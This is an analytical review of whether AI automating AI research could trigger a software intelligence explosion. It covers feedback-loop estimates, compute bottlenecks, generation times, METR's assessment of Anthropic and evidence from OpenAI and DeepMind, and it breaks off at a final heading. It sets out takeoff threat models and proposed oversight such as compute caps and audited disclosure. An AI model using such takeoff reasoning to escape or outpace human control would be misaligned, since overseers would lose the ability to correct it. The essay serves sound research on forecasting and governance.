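The fourfold gain is probably too high. It comes from people's reports about their own work, and they were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from the amount of code Anthropic's staff now produce that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Twofold is a lower bound, but if the true gain were close to it, the loop would be half as strong.

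Making people more productive also raises total research effort by a smaller factor. Laboratories spend a large part of their research budgets on compute for experiments, and AI that makes engineers faster does not supply more of it. A 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of only about 1.6. The loop's strength would then be 0.19, which is about five times too weak and agrees with the lower end of Naam's range.

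The estimate of the return to research, r, could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues estimated r by dividing growth rates, the method that overstated it almost threefold for chess. They also assumed that research effort triples each year. That assumption may be out of date, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than they assumed, r is lower than they estimated.

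On the other side, estimates of how fast efficiency is improving go as high as tenfold a year when they include every stage of training. That alone would push the loop over the threshold, but it fits the observed trend only if each factor of 2.72 adds fewer than 6.5 points to the index. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so with tenfold efficiency growth and 6.5 points per factor, the index would have risen by about 25 points a year. Ho and colleagues found a trend of only 13 to 16 in 2025. Reducing the points per factor to match that trend brings the loop back to between 0.6 and 0.8. If efficiency triples each year instead, 6.5 points per factor predicts a rise of 16 to 18 points, which is much closer to the trend.

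The calculation leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data that improve the next AI. Including it would strengthen the feedback, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this effect to be slower than the software loop. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, but investors still pay for much of their research, so how much better AI increases research budgets depends partly on what investors expect.

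### Whether the feedback is getting stronger

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI made little difference to research at first and the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, each of those nine already contributed as much as the threshold requires.

Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely helped AI researchers, because neither model was useful for their work, while the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them a lot. OpenAI's hundredfold shift of compute towards coding agents suggests that the company finds them much more useful than before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed supports that possibility.

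Progress could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a process that uses half of a training run's compute, the whole run can become at most twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, so they think growth spurts are likely.

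Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the goal of a public contest in which people had already found many improvements. The agents found some speed-ups cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent speed-up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches saves the pickers a lot of work at first, but buying more of the same robots doesn't get the apples at the top. A taller robot would, so the comparison leaves open how much a more capable model would find.

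This is a reason to be careful with values of r that come from human research. Applying them to AI means assuming that AI labour has the same diminishing returns as human labour. If returns fall faster for AI, a million copies of a model could add much less than the equation implies.

Better data could narrow the range considerably, and AI companies already have much of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They found no public figures for spending on running AI for research. Estimating the third elasticity would require an experiment in which a company randomly assigned its researchers a newer or older model and compared how much each group achieved.

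## Do computing power and training time limit the speed?

The simplest form of the growth equation has research labour as its only input and assumes that each improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a company has to train a better model before that model can help develop the next one. Even if AI supplied unlimited research labour tomorrow, the company would still have the same chips, and its training runs would take just as long.

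### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips

A shortage matters less if something else can replace what is missing. Buses and trams are substitutes, because a city short of trams can run more buses. Buses and drivers are complements, because a city with 100 buses gains nothing by hiring a 101st driver for the same shift.

Better research may or may not make up for a shortage of chips. A good researcher can design one experiment that answers two questions, or work out on paper that an idea will fail, so more thought can reduce the number of chips needed. But somebody eventually has to run the experiment, and a thousand good ideas waiting for the same chips may be no more useful than ten.

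Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Substitutes have a σ above 1 and complements a σ below 1. At 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Suppose chips and researchers start out equally important, and AI then multiplies the researchers while the chips stay the same. Total research effort would grow like this:

| Researchers | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
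|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 100 times | 2.0 times |

In the last column, research effort never more than doubles, however many researchers AI supplies. This ceiling depends on the chips' initial share of research effort. If that share were a tenth instead of half, the ceiling would be ten times the starting level. So if chips and researchers are complements, a runaway on fixed hardware is very unlikely, but years of progress in months might still be possible.

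*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds chips to the growth equation in this way. If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion has the usual condition that the return to research, r, must be above 1. If σ is below 1, chips limit research effort, and an explosion would require each advance to make the next one easier without extra effort. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

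To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the companies responded by using much more of it per employee, they were presumably treating it as a substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu found that for each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. That would put σ at about 2.6, making compute and researchers strong substitutes.

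They then tried a second version of the model. As a company's best AI models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, so what counts may be how many nearly full-size experiments its chips can run. In this version σ came out at −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

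Both results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling, so the companies were buying more compute as it got cheaper, as they would with a substitute. The second version uses the price of a full-size experiment, which was rising because models grew faster than compute prices fell, so the companies were spending more on something they couldn't do without.

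The data can't show which version is right, and they are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The first estimate isn't very robust either, since it falls to 0.89, just on the complements side, in one of their checks where they price compute differently.

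Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, is very different. It puts only 10 per cent of the company's research and development compute in final training runs and the other 90 per cent in experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. Epoch's figure shows that OpenAI found experiments very valuable, but not that extra researchers would be useless without more experiments, because a company would also spend heavily on experiments if they were a cheap substitute for researchers. It does mean that a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't free up much compute by giving up its final training runs.

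Some people assume a value of σ in between. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which makes σ equal to 1. With a hundred times as much labour and the same chips, progress would be nearly 13 times as fast. But a runaway on fixed hardware would need an r above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of above 1. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated r at 1, while Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4 before allowing for the shortage of chips.

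Tadepalli also points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips. METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but AI's share falls to less than half once Tadepalli counts the added chips.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

How much computing power limits the speed of progress depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. If AI became better than people at making such predictions, the shortage of chips would matter less and less.

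The history of language models suggests that small tests can be misleading. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the improvements responsible. They took a small modern model, undid the improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. With published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was still less than a factor of 100.

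Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gains by comparing models of different sizes. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more in large models, contributed another factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total gain was a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that help larger models more account for 88 per cent of it.

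For someone training a very small model, with about 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold over the same period.

If future improvements are like this, a fixed stock of chips would slow progress. Companies would not get the extra gains from applying a good algorithm to ever larger training runs. They would also find it harder to discover good algorithms, because the best ones might look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test.

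These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million numerical settings, and small errors in the trend would change the final factors a lot. The 2024 paper reported a negligible effect from algorithms that change how performance improves with size. Gundlach and colleagues' study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

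Their results also imply that a growth rate of algorithmic efficiency means little unless one knows which model the new ones were compared with. In their hypothetical example, a developer trains a series of similar transformers, each with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the series seems to get 63 per cent more efficient every year. Compared with a simpler transformer, every model in the series is twice as efficient, so efficiency does not grow.

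In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that such algorithms make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, against recent models. As an illustration, he imagines an algorithm that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the saving rises smoothly between those sizes, the hundred-thousandfold increase in compute makes the algorithm look 3.6 times better. At the rate training compute has been growing, the same effect over three months would be only about 4 per cent. A company that measured progress this way would barely overstate what it could do with fixed compute. But Davidson doesn't know whether companies measure it this way, and he asks them to publish the data.

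### Recent progress at Anthropic

Recent AI progress does not seem to have depended mainly on larger training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

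This is good evidence that a company can advance the frontier without enormous training runs. It also eases the shortage of chips in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because a company whose best models take a tenth as much compute can run ten times as many full-size experiments. But 10^26 is only an upper limit for most of the models, so we can't tell from it how fast Anthropic's training runs have been growing.

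It also doesn't show that the company could have made the same progress with a fixed stock of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on compute in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, a year's spending would be more than ninety times the 2023 total. Some of that compute serves customers, but the researchers who found the better algorithms almost certainly had far more chips for experiments each year. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

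Anthropic's figures suggest that the size of the final training run matters less than many outsiders thought. People often confuse it with the number of chips available for experiments, which could matter as much as ever, since no leading company has tried to keep up its pace of progress without adding more.

### Each round takes time

Even if chips were no obstacle, the speed would still depend on how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Toby Ord calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It ranges from seconds, when an agent rewrites the software around it, to perhaps decades, when the improvement requires a successor to the machines that print today's best chips.

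Ord illustrates why this matters with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered what would happen if AI did the work of making computers faster. Suppose computers double in speed every 24 months. If the researchers run on those computers, each doubling also makes them twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and so on, which adds up to 48 months, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years.

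Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In reality, each doubling takes more work than the last, but for chips this would make little difference. If we ignore duplicated work, the r of about 5 for chips implies that each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the one before instead of 50 per cent, so the total would be about 56 months instead of 48.

A minimum length for each doubling makes a much bigger difference. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After 46.5 months, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth doubling, which would have taken about three weeks, instead takes a month, as does every later one. Growth becomes exponential and, though still extremely fast, never becomes infinite.

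| Minimum length of a doubling | When growth becomes steady | Speed by then | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | After 42 months | 8 times | 4 times a year |
| 3 months | After 45 months | 16 times | 16 times a year |
| 1 month | After 46.5 months | 32 times | 4,096 times a year |

The early years are nearly the same in all three cases, so we could learn little from measuring them about how fast growth will eventually be. The minimum for chips can hardly be as low as a month, because chips take longer than that to make.

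Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Vinge had used, showed in 1999 and 2003 that this kind of growth could become infinite even if computers did not improve exponentially. If the tenth generation of computers is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth is 400 times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of the first round's time, which adds up to only about 1.64 times the first round. If the tenth generation is only 10 times as fast and the twentieth 20 times, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That sum eventually passes any limit, so infinitely many rounds would take for ever.

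Ord turns this into a theorem. When an AI's ability grows in rounds, it reaches a finite-time singularity if two conditions hold, and only then:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any limit.

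Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If every round takes at least a month, there are at most twelve in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, however large the gains are. But if the rounds shrink quickly enough, even small, shrinking gains can add up without limit in a finite time.

Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting these conditions. Suppose each round takes a month and squares the AI's ability on some scale, from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Its ability eventually overtakes any exponential but is finite at every date. The usual equations leave out this possibility because they let improvements feed back continuously. In those equations, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that some continuous growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity,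 as in the equation dA/dt = A × log A. This equation could apply if each of A researchers became slightly more productive as their number grew. Kurzweil had favoured the same equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time, which would divide an intelligence explosion into phases. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards the pace of machines, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI nears some upper limit, which could be far below the highest intelligence possible. For example, the best neural network might be much worse than the best design of another kind, or there might be too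 little training data on some subjects.

Better algorithms can shorten the generation time, but only by using up gains that could have made the model better. Suppose training takes 100 days and algorithms become four times as efficient. On the same chips, a company could train an equally good model in 25 days or a much better one in 100. It could also train for 50 days, using one doubling of efficiency for speed and the other for ability. A company that always chose the best possible model would never shorten its training runs.

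### What a takeoff of hours, months or years would require

Nobody knows how much algorithmic efficiency must improve for a takeoff, but as a rough yardstick, suppose it must double ten times, which is about a thousandfold gain.

Vinge's hard takeoff lasts less than 100 hours, so each doubling would have to take less than ten. That is too short to train a large model with today's methods or to obtain more chips. The improvements would have to come from better prompts, better code for running the model and better software around it. Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. A takeoff of hours would therefore need either a model with enormous unused ability or a training method that takes hours and little compute. It would also need most ideas to work without large experiments.

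A takeoff of several months is less demanding. Ten doublings of a month each would take ten months, leaving time to train existing models further and perhaps to train one or two large new ones. For the chips to suffice, small experiments would have to predict large results fairly well, and extra thought would have to make many experiments unnecessary. If σ is 1 or higher, r would also have to be high enough to stop the doublings from getting much longer. If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort would have to be high, as it would be if chips counted for only a tenth of that effort.

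A takeoff would probably take years if any of three conditions held. If useful experiments have to be nearly full size, progress can speed up only as fast as companies add chips or learn to get useful results from smaller models. If most new algorithms help only in larger training runs, progress also depends on adding chips. And if each doubling requires a new large model that takes six months to design, train and test, ten doublings take five years, however clever the researchers are.

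### Experiments and disclosures that would narrow the range

AI companies could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This is expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their guesses would be weaker evidence than an experiment, but better than 27 observations with an assumed ratio of research to training.

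Another useful test would be to try each new algorithm at several sizes and publish how the saving changes with size. If small tests usually predicted the large result, a software intelligence explosion would look more likely. Developers already have much of this information because they have to decide which ideas are worth a full-size run.

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models from scratch and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. A fall from six months to three and then to six weeks would be a clearer warning than a rise in test scores. Growth rates alone can be misleading. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, ability would never become infinite, though the first few months might look like the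 approach to a singularity. Some measures can also become infinite harmlessly. The average time between a system's mistakes does so when the system stops making any, even if it is good only at the tasks in the test.

Companies have begun to publish a little about how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does and where the compute goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of the company's research and development compute in one week of July 2026. Tracking such figures over time, alongside the growth of algorithmic efficiency, would show whether progress follows the supply of chips for experiments or the supply of AI labour.

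Limiting compute would be an even better test. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move chips away from work on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If companies accepted the cap and progress hardly slowed, chips would be less of a bottleneck than most people think.

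Companies have a commercial reason to keep the most useful data secret. Anthropic let the evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) see confidential evidence but redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Auditors could avoid part of this problem by publishing only a few aggregate figures, such as the growth in compute for experiments and the average generation time, without describing any algorithms.

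## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI can make individual researchers much faster without making their company's models improve much faster, because the researchers still have to wait for experiments. The amount of code researchers produce is therefore weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. Even if a company's models do improve faster, the cause may be something other than AI tools, such as more chips or a new training method.

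### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough measurement so far. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

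The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included every developer's models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration was a measurement error.

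The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The growing supply of chips for experiments could still have contributed, and Tadepalli thinks it accounts for much of the acceleration.

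The public can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted several key measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that either. METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

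Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), crossing it requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently" do so.

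In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version's central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, but the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its own assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering further gains.

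### Recent scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Outsiders can use Epoch AI's public index to look for an acceleration across the whole field. The table shows the highest score at various dates. The scores up to March 2026 come from Epoch AI's data on the frontier, and the last two come from its newsletters.

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
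| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, level with Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Between 5 March and 23 October 2026, the best score rose at about 16 points a year, close to that trend. Extending the period by 17 days to include the release of Fable 5.2 raises the rate to about 23 points a year, 1.6 times the trend.

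An estimate that changes this much with one release is fragile. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, GPT-5.3 Codex, is six points wide, more than the jump from 169 to 174. Fable 5.2's score was probably not a fluke, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Scores were therefore rising quickly at several companies.

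Even a clear acceleration in the scores would not show that AI was doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, gave them more computing power to work through each question, and trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning. People could have found these methods without help from AI. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. It was based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training.

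High scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular programming benchmark. As models approach the top score on each test, developers need new tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

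### Training loss at OpenAI

Training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, is harder to saturate. Developers can calculate it for a base model, one that has finished pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, but has not yet learned to follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness what a model learns during pretraining. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on in-house code kept out of their training data.

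Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose on average by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it. Under standard scaling laws, they would have expected a slowdown.

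The sevenfold figure is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Models became much more capable in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other training done after pretraining. A company that neglected pretraining for three years and then returned to it could produce the same sudden speedup without any help from AI.

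The timing also makes it unlikely that AI agents started the acceleration. The bend comes in February 2026, and OpenAI must have designed and begun training the first models after it some months earlier. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its typical researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. Agents may well have helped keep the loss falling since February. That would match METR's view of Anthropic, where other factors seem to have mattered at first and AI more later.

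The measurement is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which can alter the loss even if a model is no better at prediction. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of code. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

### What the companies count

The most widely quoted figures concern code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited the figures, and that the company published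 them days after filing to go public.

Kwa (2026) infers a productivity gain of more than twofold from an eightfold rise in code, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. As a simple illustration, suppose that code contributes a third of the value of research, so that an eightfold rise in code multiplies the total by the cube root of eight, which is two. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount has risen only fourfold and the gain drops to about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

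Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, by the company's count. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000 worth.

An agent's working day may be worth much more or much less than a person's. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that they also had many more chips to run them on.

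OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for less technical help, which is a small sign of a real change. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from similar facts. In October 2026, the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had kept rising steadily. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment in its organisation.

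The 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how much time people spent. A change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that a programmer half wrote. The steady index is better evidence against a speed-up. But in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or he may have been using the term for any use of AI in research. Without an updated index, the October measurement deserves more weight than his remark.

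### Why people misjudge their own gains

The best-known reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but the programmers had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

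The trial is poor evidence about the effect of today's models, but it shows how far programmers can misjudge their own speed. They thought a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 80 with it, when it actually took 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported in March 2026 would be about 2.7-fold.

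METR had trouble repeating its 2025 trial, which had shown that people overrate AI, because programmers had come to depend on AI. METR (2026) reported that some of them held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One compared working the old way to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. These are probably the tasks where AI saves the most time, so leaving them out likely made the follow-up underestimate how useful AI is.

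In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

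AI can speed up someone's work more than it increases the work's value. Suppose someone used to do ten important tasks a month, and with AI they do the same ten plus another twenty that are each worth a third as much. They now do three times as many tasks, but the value of their work has increased by only two-thirds. In a real example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But nobody would have spent four years on that job, so Anthropic did not gain four years of research.

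METR gives reasons to think even the value figures may be too high. For example, its own staff gave lower estimates than other people did.

Anthropic got the fourfold figure by polling 130 research staff. It tried to avoid this problem by asking about their output on projects they would have worked on anyway, and it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research says that the claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

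METR had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the question wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence. So staff surveys have been unreliable evidence both for and against the claim that AI is speeding up research.

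A better method is to give everyone the same task and randomly assign them an older or newer model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart.

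Cunningham and colleagues wanted this kind of experiment to measure the feedback loop. They calculated that each index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, a speed-up of 1.8 would be enough only if the two models were no more than about four points apart, and they are probably further apart than that. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the goal is clear and the computer gives a score within minutes, so the gain on a whole research project could be much smaller.

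### Whether AI can carry out a whole project

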